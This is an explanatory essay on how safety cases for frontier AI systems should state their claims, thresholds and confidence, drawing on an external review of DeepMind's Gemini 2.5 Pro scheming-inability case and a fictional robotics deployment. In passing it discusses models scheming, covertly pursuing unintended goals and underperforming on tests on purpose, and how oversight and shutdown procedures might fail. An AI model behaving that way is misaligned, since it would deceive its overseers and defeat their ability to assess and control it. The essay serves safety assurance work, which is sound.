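# How safety cases for frontier AI systems should state their conclusions

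## What a safety case is and what its conclusion is for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, usually before someone decides whether the system may be built or operated. Researchers, governments and AI companies have recently begun to write them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A safety case has one main conclusion, the top-level claim, which the rest of the document supports. For a frontier model, this claim might be that releasing it to the public poses no unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

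The most important word in the definition is "argument". The developer has to explain why the information in the safety case is enough to conclude that the system is safe. A collection of relevant information is not a safety case, and neither is a checklist of good practices that the developer followed, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The UK Ministry of Defence, whose definition many writers on AI borrow, asks that the case be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", according to the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*.

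### From reactors to language models

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally set design rules and checked that companies followed them. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in this approach, because a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. Under a safety case regime, the company chooses its own methods and must persuade someone that they are sufficient. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator has to approve the case before it will license the facility.

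Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, though most practitioners think they do. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance, because it is very difficult to write an adequate one and difficult to spot a bad one.

Safety cases came to AI through company policy. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards as those capabilities grow. The idea for such a policy came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Early on, two developers included something like a safety case in their plans for more dangerous models.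 Anthropic's plans referred to "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's referred to a safety case that a red team (people whose job is to attack it) would validate. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases one of its research programmes.

A developer's framework is a policy for the whole company, while a safety case concerns one system. A developer can show that its model falls below every danger threshold in its framework and still not have a safety case, because it must also argue that a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release.

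Safety engineers have some objections to how the AI field has borrowed the safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that much AI work treats it as something to write once the model exists, whereas in other industries it is developed alongside the design and stays in use until the system is retired. They note that we trust aircraft because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and not only because test flights succeeded. They warn of "paper safety", the practice of writing documents that rubber-stamp a conclusion already reached. The disagreement is more about practice than principle, since Buhl and colleagues also want a living document. But it affects what a conclusion can mean, because showing that tests of the finished model found nothing wrong is weaker than showing that the model was built so that a particular failure could not happen.

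### The parts of a safety case

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through an example about cyberattacks. They used a notation with the plain name of Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Claims are statements about the world, evidence is what supports the most specific of them, and arguments are the steps that join one level to the next. Much simplified, one branch of their example runs as follows:

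1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model cannot raise a person without technical expertise to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
3. The model does not reach a set score on two suites of test tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
4. The test results, with the records of how the evaluators obtained them, bear this out.

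The first line is the top-level claim of this small case, the second and third are sub-claims, and the fourth is evidence. In a complete safety case, the first line would itself be a sub-claim, next to others about biological weapons or loss of control.

The developer gets from the first line to the second by breaking cyber risk into particular threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and examining the easiest ones. If the model cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks, it probably cannot help with harder ones. This decomposition works only if the list includes every threat that matters. Because the developer cannot let a novice attack a real power grid, it then substitutes test exercises for the real attack. In a typical exercise, the model has to recover a string of characters hidden in a target system. The substitution works only if failure at the exercises is a reliable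 sign of failure in the world. Goemans and colleagues write such assumptions into the diagram as explicit claims. This is perhaps the most useful feature of the notation, because readers can see the steps between the test scores and the conclusion and what each step assumes.

The context also matters, which covers who can use the model, how they can access it and which safeguards are in place. A developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose files it has let the public download. The same test scores therefore support a weaker conclusion about safety when the files are public.

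Even this careful template has a gap. Feakins and colleagues complain that its branch on novel cyberattacks goes straight from claim to evidence, with no argument between them. The complaint seems fair. The evidence consists of monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the case and a plan for taking the model offline, and readers have to work out for themselves why these would keep the risk acceptable.

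A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument. Goemans and colleagues list several against their own template. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly. A hostile state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws and so get better results from the model than the evaluators could. Either doubt, if correct, would remove a reason for thinking the model safe without proving it dangerous, and the developer would have to answer the doubt or find another reason.

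The cyber example is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm, even without safeguards. A developer may instead argue that safeguards would stop the system (control), that the system could do harm but reliably will not (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have checked it (deference). Inability is the simplest and best understood of these arguments, and developers have mostly relied on it, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imagined model whose test results no longer ruled out a catastrophic capability. The developers of such a model cannot use an inability argument, even if the model does in fact lack the capability.

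### The three parties

The developer writes a safety case, a reviewer who did not write it assesses it, and a decision-maker then acts. The reviewer may be inside or outside the company. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues draw this process as a loop in which the reviewer or the decision-maker can send the case back with comments. The parties may overlap, as when a regulator both reviews the case and grants the licence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, all of them sit within the company. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. How the developer's own interests affect such an arrangement is a separate problem.

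The developer treats the conclusion as a target and uses it to decide which evidence to gather and which later changes to the model would call for a new case. The reviewer needs the conclusion to be definite enough that it could turn out to be false.

The decision-maker will seldom read the test logs, but has to know what the conclusion covers and how much doubt remains. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this person may now sign off a case that nobody involved properly understands, because release schedules are tight and AI tools can produce coherent documents without any human understanding behind them. They propose that the decision-maker write a second, small case with the claim "my understanding is sufficient to make this decision", supported by evidence that he or she can explain,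 reason about, predict from, challenge and revise the main case. They devised tests of these abilities using the example of a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so it is unknown whether they would identify an executive who is confident but ill-informed.

### Claim, verdict and decision

Reports on AI safety often conflate the claim, the verdict and the decision. The claim is about the system, and it is true or false regardless of what anyone writes. The verdict is a reviewer's judgment of whether the evidence in the case shows that the risk is acceptable, shows that it is unacceptable, or leaves the matter unresolved. Better evidence can change the verdict even if the model stays the same. The decision is about what to do, and it may depend on matters that the safety case leaves out, such as the downsides of delay. Goemans and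 colleagues, for instance, leave the model's benefits out of their template and assume that someone else has already weighed them in setting the level of acceptable risk.

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a claim, its supporting argument and the evidence can differ. The claim was that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that such harm would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances. The evidence was test results meant to show that the model did not meet these requirements.

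An outside team of six spent about four person-months reviewing this argument and published the result as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that mattered, that it lacks them in actual deployment. They also produced a defeater for the premise about stealth, using the July 2024 incident in which a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone hiding anything. The incident shows that severe harm can come through a trusted channel when ordinary controls fail, which DeepMind's argument had not allowed for, though it does not show that Gemini could do something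 similar.

For a high-stakes deployment, this leaves the claim unresolved. It may still be true, and the review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause a disaster by scheming. Google released the model, but the reviewers could not tell from the public documents whether the safety case had played any part in that decision or was only exploratory research. If it was research, DeepMind could fairly object to being held to the standard for a deployment case, which the reviewers say they applied. But then the public does not know what argument the release did rest on. Readers who see a published safety case and a released model will naturally suppose that someone accepted the safety case and therefore approved the release, but there is no evidence that this happened here.

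A developer can also decide to hold a system back before anyone has shown it to be dangerous. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra models "may have" a critical level of cyber capability, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. It kept a significant number of workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it gathered more evidence of alignment. The finding that the models "may have" this capability was enough for a decision to wait, though it would be useless as the conclusion of a safety case.

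### System cards and risk reports

The most common document developers publish about the safety of their models is the system card, which accompanies a release and reports how the developer tested the model and the results. System cards, like most of what developers publish about safety, are not safety cases. Buhl and colleagues suggest that system cards arguably make inability arguments implicitly. The reader sees low scores on dangerous tasks and infers that the model is safe. In a safety case, the developer has to write down that inference, so a reviewer can dispute it.

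A risk report comes closer to a safety case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish reports that explain how a model's capabilities, the threats it might pose and the safeguards against them fit together, and that assess the overall risk. The reports must also give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify that risk. Such a report contains an argument, but its conclusion need not be that the risk is acceptable. Suppose a report put the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people at one in a thousand. Even if the estimate were sound, the reader would need a threshold to compare it with. Buhl and colleagues offer one in ten million as an illustration, and by that standard the risk is ten thousand times too high. A company might still hold that the benefits outweigh the risk, but that is a separate conclusion and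 needs different evidence.

Anthropic's policy contains both sorts of conclusion, but the company has promised only one of them. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold, which is close to asking for a safety case. Anthropic says it expects to meet this standard for some of the thresholds but cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because a careful company that paused might let careless ones set the pace of development. It does require itself to produce the risk report.

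The two kinds of document were already separate in February 2026, under the previous version of the policy. That version required an affirmative case about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Although this determination meant that the policy did not require an affirmative case, Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

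## What the claim must specify

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claimed that an "AI model X" in a "deployment Y" "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Before outside reviewers could test the claim, they had to decide what several of the words meant and supply descriptions that DeepMind had left out (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

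A testable top-level claim has to specify the system, where it is used, the harm and its size, the acceptance threshold (the level of risk above which the system counts as unacceptable), and how long the claim holds. If any of these is missing, the developer can respond to almost any contrary evidence by saying that it concerns some other system, place, harm or time.

### The system and the place of use

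"AI model" could mean the trained model alone or the model together with its scaffold (the software that lets it work through a task in steps), its tools, its memory, and the people and programs that monitor it. The reviewers sketched a realistic internal deployment and counted eleven components, of which DeepMind had tested only the central language model. A model that shows little grasp of its circumstances when tested alone may get the missing information in use, from its instructions or from stored records of earlier work, so the claim about the deployed system could be false even if the test results are accurate.

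The developer must also state whether the system includes its safeguards. DeepMind presented an inability argument, which should hold without safeguards. But the reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded its claim broadly, because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, the claim covers both the model and its overseers. Barrett and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's argument was a control case rather than an inability case, and they seem to be right. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the model elsewhere, where the same oversight may be missing.

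DeepMind limited its case to "internal deployment" but did not say whether this meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The same model could do far more damage if deployed across Google, so the reviewers could not tell how much evidence they should demand.

The place of use matters even more to a customer. In their trial of August 2026, Barrett and colleagues tried to use DeepMind's safety case as part of the case for a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people. DeepMind's case did not transfer, because its claim was made for use inside Google, and a customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight with it. Suppliers of railway equipment deal with this problem by publishing "safety application conditions", which set out the assumptions under which a claim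 about a part holds and the duties of whoever builds that part into a larger system. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply something similar with their models.

### The harm, the threshold and the period

DeepMind's safety case does not define "severe harm". In a separate 2025 paper on its approach to safety, DeepMind described such harms as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold open because it thought society should decide it. Leaving that decision to society is reasonable, but it gives a reviewer nothing to test. The reviewers therefore wrote their own definition: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They drew on New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and on a scale that a British security agency uses. Feakins and colleagues cite a definition of catastrophic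 harm that starts at billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, so an accident that killed 200 people could meet the reviewers' definition but not this one.

The threshold for severe harm can decide whether a piece of evidence counts. DeepMind had relied on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers cited two incidents against it. One was the CrowdStrike failure, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The other was at Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 when faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss was too small to be severe by the reviewers' own definition, but it would easily count for RobotCorp, which set its limit at $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

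The claim must also cover the same causes of harm as the argument. DeepMind argued about harm through scheming, but its top-level claim covered every way a misaligned model might cause severe harm. Read literally, the claim could even include harm from people misusing the model. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind narrow the claim or add arguments about the other causes.

The words "could not" allow for no risk, but in the summary of the same paper, DeepMind called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. A threshold should specify how much risk that "almost" allows. DeepMind set no target, so nobody can say how good its tests needed to be. Engineers in other industries typically have to show that systems that could cause severe harm have a failure probability of around one in a billion, and the reviewers note that no known method can show this by testing a system only from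 the outside. DeepMind's tests could therefore never have met that standard, though they might have provided some of the evidence needed for a threshold of one in a hundred.

A threshold need not be a number. British safety regulation holds that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that this principle lets the person responsible stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they gained. Under this standard, a critic could refute the claim by pointing to a cheap and effective precaution the developer had not taken, even if the risk was already small. The claim has to specify which kind of threshold applies, because a system could pass one and fail the other.

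Finally, the claim must state how long it holds. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors to the model within four months, but gave no measurable sign that would show when it had expired. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and the reviewers objected that DeepMind would spend those months trying to add some of them, since planning and awareness of its circumstances also make a model more useful. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a company building on someone else's model cannot freeze the system on which it gathered its evidence, because the supplier may update the model without notice. The claim therefore needs both an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it early or require new tests.

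RobotCorp's claim was better specified. It covered three months of use, and its evidence applied only to a stated model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changed, the coding agent could propose code but not add it to the product until RobotCorp had repeated its checks. RobotCorp also counted harm over the whole life of the robots that ran the agent's code. Counting only harm that occurred within the three months would have left out most of the risk, because a fault may go unnoticed in a robot for years.

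### What the evidence about Gemini supported

DeepMind needed to show only that Gemini lacked either stealth or situational awareness. It used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers weighed the results by asking how much more one should expect them if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim C and evidence E, the support depends on this ratio:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

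The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference to how likely the claim is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without situational awareness would fail a set of tasks 95 per cent of the time, while a model that had it but was clumsy with tools would fail 80 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 1.2, so a failure is very weak evidence that the model lacks situational awareness.

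Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. A model could fail them for lack of awareness, but also for lack of persistence or skill with tools. Only two of the five stealth tests carried much weight. The reviewers did not publish ratios, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they judged that the evidence for both abilities gave moderate support to the claim about DeepMind's tasks and weak support to the claim about deployment. The two reviewers who did the weighing thought it was a good discipline but did not find the outputs directly useful.

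A claim can be testable and still be too narrow for a deployment decision. DeepMind could have made its claim match the evidence by limiting it to results on the sixteen tests it ran, but someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know more than that.

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case fails, partly to offset the bias of its authors:

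- **The tests cannot support the claim.** The model might have underperformed on purpose, and the tests covered too little. They also recorded what the model did, whereas the claim was about what it was able to do. DeepMind gave no argument that tests of behaviour are a sufficient method for a claim this serious.
- **DeepMind had not justified its reliance on human oversight.** It assumed that people would oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee employees. It did not specify who would do this or with what authority, and the comparison with employees is doubtful for systems that work much faster and in many copies.
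- **Evidence about the product is not enough.** Safety-critical industries also expect evidence about the organisation. It should control changes to the product, protect its testing equipment from interference, give someone the authority to stop a release and employ competent people.

Better wording would have answered some of these objections. For example, DeepMind could have named the oversight it relied on and limited the claim to one version of the model. But no rewording would justify the inference from test scores to inability in deployment, because the problem is the evidence.

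### Five forms of claim

DeepMind's claim was a flat yes-or-no statement. A developer can also state a probability, give a verbal grade, compare the system with another one, or claim compliance with a framework. Different evidence would refute each form.

| Form | Example | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no statement | The model cannot cause severe harm in this deployment. | One case in which it does, or a convincing demonstration that it can |
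| Probability over a period | The chance of the harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. | Measured failure rates that imply a higher figure |
| Verbal grade | The risk is very low. | None, unless the author has tied the grade to a range |
| Comparison | The system is no more dangerous than the one it replaces. | Worse results than the older system under the same conditions |
| Compliance | The model is below every danger threshold in the developer's framework. | A valid test result above a threshold, or a required test that the developer skipped |

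A yes-or-no claim that a model is unable to do something is very hard to establish, though easy to refute in principle, because a model that fails a test today may pass it with better instructions or tools. DeepMind made its task harder by adding "even if it was misaligned" to its claim. The reviewers call this part untestable, but that is perhaps too strong. Developers could train a version of the model to misbehave and test that version, although it might be a poor guide to a model that had become misaligned by accident.

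A probability makes the remaining risk explicit, but experience alone can seldom confirm a small probability. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of harm in three months is below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 three-month periods without harm, or about 7,500 years of one deployment. In practice, the company has to estimate the figure from rates it can measure, and critics will attack those rates and the way the company combines them. A serious accident in the first three months would not disprove the claim, but it would make it very hard to believe.

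Verbal grades can mean different things to different readers, though they appeal to authors who do not trust their own numbers. In the fictional scenario, RobotCorp's safety rules called for a "very low risk" of physical harm to workers. Two people could agree that the agent met this rule while one took it to mean 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million. The research team had to replace the phrase with a number and a definition of harm before they could build an argument.

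A developer who makes a comparative claim, such as "no worse than baseline", does not have to estimate the absolute risk. Lee and colleagues describe such claims as a common response when there is no correct answer to check the AI system against. They warn that the baseline is often an existing process that was never formally certified. If that process already causes serious accidents, a system that is no worse will go on causing them, so the developer also has to argue that the baseline is acceptable. The baseline must also be measured well. DeepMind compared Gemini's stealth with that of people, but it had only a few noisy human results, and on two of the five tasks the comparison showed the opposite of what DeepMind needed for its argument.

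Compliance is usually the easiest claim to check, but it can be true of a dangerous model. Google's model card for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had not reached the alert threshold for any critical capability level, the levels at which Google DeepMind's framework calls for action. But the framework covers only misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, so a model could stay below all its thresholds and still cause severe harm through an ordinary mistake. Feakins and colleagues compare such levels with the safety integrity levels of older industries, where a risk assessment determines how much a safety measure must reduce the risk, and industry standards usually support the levels. AI developers write their own levels under voluntary commitments, so they must argue separately that the levels are adequate.

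### RobotCorp's number and its conditional conclusion

Barrett and colleagues stated RobotCorp's claim as a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that its Gemini 2.5 coding agent would cause unacceptable harm over the next three months. They assigned half of this limit, 1 in 20,000, to harms that involve human malice and half to harms that do not. They split the second half equally between mistakes and scheming, which left 1 in 40,000 for each.

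Such allowances add up only if every possible accident belongs to exactly one branch. The researchers assigned accidents with several causes to the branch of the dominant cause, but they had not yet tried this rule on such accidents. They left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases, which were outside the project, and developed only part of the branch on scheming. Within that branch, an agent might cause harm through the code it writes for robots or by acting directly on RobotCorp's own systems. The researchers had not divided the allowance of 1 in 40,000 between the two, but they had already given all of it to the robot code, which leaves nothing for direct action on RobotCorp's systems.

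The larger problem is that the 1 in 10,000 limit has no derivation. The researchers list this among the open defeaters of their own case, along with the lack of any assessment of confidence. One in 10,000 every three months is about one in 2,500 a year. If 10,000 companies used such an agent and each only just met the limit, we should expect about four unacceptable harms a year across the industry, each of them a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. RobotCorp's case contains no reasoning that would help anyone decide whether that is tolerable.

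The researchers also did not claim to have established the figure. RobotCorp first wanted to know whether it could deploy the agent. The researchers could not make a case for deployment, so they changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should pay for further work on controls and evidence. The planned controls included checks on all the agent's code before it reached the product, and physical limits on the robots that software could not override. Much of the evidence for these controls was still marked "to be gathered". The researchers concluded that a case for deployment "could be made" once the controls existed and the evidence met its objectives.

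Because this conclusion is conditional, an accident at a company without the controls would not refute it. A critic would have to show that RobotCorp could not build the controls to their specification, or that the controls could all meet it and still leave too much risk, for instance because several checks miss the same faults. The conclusion is useful for deciding on funding, although the researchers admit that they did not weigh the cost of the controls against the expected gain in productivity. It does not support deploying the agent now. The top-level claim should include the condition. It is currently a plain statement that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, and someone who saw only that line would think that RobotCorp had finished the work.

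### Rewriting a vague claim

An imaginary company that makes warehouse robots states, "Our coding assistant poses a very low risk in internal use." It could make this claim testable in five steps.

1. **Name the system.** "Our coding assistant" becomes version 3.1 of the assistant with its present scaffold. It has permission to propose changes to the code but not to accept them, and automatic checks run on every change.
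2. **Name the place of use.** "Internal use" becomes use by the product software team, on code for the warehouse robots. If another department wants the assistant, it needs another claim.
3. **Define the harm.** "Risk" becomes the chance that the assistant's code causes a death or a loss above $10 million in a single incident, at any time in the life of the robots that run it. Mistakes and scheming both count. Deliberate sabotage by an employee does not, and the company deals with it in a separate safety case.
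4. **Set the threshold and give its source.** Suppose the company will tolerate one such incident in 1,000 years from all its robot software, and allots a tenth of this allowance to code from the assistant. That makes 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 40,000 for each three months of new code. "Very low" becomes "below 1 in 40,000", and anyone who disagrees can dispute the tolerance or the share.
5. **Set the period.** The claim covers code written from January to March, and it lapses earlier if the company changes the version, scaffold, permissions or checks.

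The claim now reads:

> Version 3.1 of the coding assistant will write code for the product software team from January to March, under its current scaffold, permissions and checks. The probability that this code ever causes a death or a loss above $10 million in a single incident, other than through deliberate sabotage by an employee, is below 1 in 40,000. The claim lapses if the version, scaffold, permissions or checks change.

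The company cannot wait for accidents to test this claim, so it has to argue from rates that it can measure. Suppose it estimates that the assistant writes four dangerous changes in three months, that the checks miss one in 200 of them, and that the robots' physical limits fail to contain one in 1,000 of those that get through. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 1 in 50,000, which is within the threshold. A reviewer then plants 1,000 known faults in the code, and the checks miss 20 of them. That is one in 50 instead of one in 200, which raises the estimated risk to 1 in 12,500, more than three times the threshold. The claim might still be true if the assistant writes fewer dangerous changes than estimated, but the company would need new evidence to show that.

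## How sure the conclusion is

Suppose the warehouse company improves its checks, measures them again and can once more claim a risk below 1 in 40,000. The manager who has to approve the assistant may still want to know how sure the company is. The 1 in 40,000 figure is the level of risk stated in the claim, while confidence is how strongly the argument and evidence justify believing the claim. A company can be very sure that a risk is high, or have only weak grounds for thinking it is low.

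Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference between a conclusion and confidence in it with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, and the record is a fair guide to the future, we can be 95 per cent confident in this one. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the forecasts are, not the weather. If the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain, our confidence in it would still be a separate figure.

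Barrett and colleagues' main example is the top-level claim of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Developers can seldom establish such a claim beyond doubt, and a yes-or-no statement does not show the decision-maker how much doubt is left. Barrett and colleagues also point out that a developer can make a weaker claim to gain more confidence in it. A claim that there is no risk at all is hard to believe, but a claim that the chance of a loss above some amount is below some percentage may be easier to support.

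### The risk if the case is wrong

Imagine a safety case that puts the chance of a catastrophe at no more than 1 in 10,000. A reviewer is 95 per cent confident that the case is right. It is tempting to treat the risk as 1 in 10,000, give or take a little, but that figure holds only if the case is right. Suppose that if the case is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10. The expected risk is then:

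(0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.000095 + 0.005 ≈ 0.0051

The total risk is about 1 in 200, some fifty times the claimed bound. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong, so the total would still be about 1 in 200 even if the developer reduced the claimed risk to zero.

The calculation follows Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who wrote it in general form. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

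P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts that risk at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster there. Nobody is that sure of an argument, so how low a risk a safety assessment can support depends mostly on the chance that it contains a mistake.

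Mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A flaw could mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but a reported risk of 1 in 10,000 can be too high by at most 1 in 10,000, while it can be too low by far more.

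The 1 in 10 is the least well supported number in the example, since nobody can measure how dangerous a system would be if the argument for its safety failed. It also has a large effect on the expected risk. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent would reduce the expected risk to about 1 in 900. Keeping confidence at 95 per cent and adding safeguards that cut the risk in a failed case from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 1 in 6,900. The safeguards would achieve this only if they did not depend on the assumption that turned out to be wrong.

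Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. The trouble has been in the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS software, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If AI is similar, reviewers should direct most of their doubt at the list of threats and the assumptions about deployment, and less at whether someone recorded the test scores correctly.

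### Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues assessed confidence using a method from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the safety of critical systems. The method applies to assurance cases, which are like safety cases but may also concern security or another critical property. Most of the method doesn't use numbers. Reviewers check the logic and the evidence, then search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and only then consider probabilities.

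An argument is sound in this method if it meets two conditions. First, whenever the sub-claims of a step are true, the claim above them must also be true. Second, the evidence for each of the lowest claims must pass a credibility threshold, after which reviewers treat that claim as true.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on the cyber template's branch about novel attacks, which Feakins and colleagues later criticised for having no argument. Barrett's team supplied one with invented details, claiming that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within five, and the developer would switch the model off within one more. These add up to seven days only if nobody waits between the stages, so the team added a "side-claim" that each stage follows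 the last without delay. Reviewers who know how companies behave in a crisis can then dispute that specific claim.

They also recorded two defeaters. Attacks made without AI have gone undetected for many weeks, so monitoring might not find a new one in a day. And executives under pressure to keep the model online might ignore the shutdown procedure, even if it worked in a drill. Under Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the claim it affects and every claim above it unsupported, no matter how many other steps in the case are sound. Someone has to refute the defeater, the developer has to change the system or the argument, or the defeater has to be accepted as a residual doubt. A residual doubt stays open, but someone has assessed, disclosed and accepted its risk.

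The people who write a safety case are poorly placed to find its defeaters, because they want the case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare them to a defence lawyer, who needs a prosecutor to argue against them. They want people from elsewhere in the company, and then outsiders, to challenge the case. They mention external reviewers of a missile defence system who discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved thought it helped that the reviewers had no strong bias towards finding the system safe.

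Residual doubts are a particular problem with novel attacks. The developer relies on monitoring because it cannot foresee these attacks, but monitoring may miss them. To accept that doubt, the developer must assess its risk, which it cannot do for attacks it cannot foresee. Barrett and colleagues noticed this circularity and suggest that developers put more emphasis on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover. That may well be good engineering, but the claim as written remains unsupported, because a doubt whose risk nobody can assess does not qualify as a residual doubt.

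The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which reviewers reach when they believe that no credible new information would change their assessment. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby approach it through logical soundness, challenge by critics, residual risks and probability. They do not equate it with certainty, because parts fail at random and evidence can mislead. It is still hard to reach for frontier AI, because people regularly find new ways to draw more capability from a model that has already passed its tests. Even reviewers who can show that they searched hard and answered every doubt they found cannot show that no others remain. If they call a case indefeasible, they should describe who searched, for how long and with what access, so that readers can judge how far to rely on that claim.

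### Weighing evidence

Reviewers need a way to decide whether evidence passes the threshold. Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures, which express how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. One of them, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio used earlier on the Gemini tests. It is zero when the ratio is 1 and grows as the evidence becomes harder to explain if the claim is false.

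Stating only how probable a claim is once the evidence is in can hide where the confidence came from. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one reviewer starts out 50 per cent sure of a claim and sees test results that are ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She ends up about 91 per cent sure. Another reviewer starts out 90 per cent sure and sees results that are only 1.1 times as likely if the claim is true. He also ends up about 91 per cent sure, although he learned almost nothing from the tests. If the first reviewer had seen his results instead, she would have gone from 50 per cent to 52. A developer that reports only the final 91 per cent may mostly be reporting what it believed before it ran the tests.

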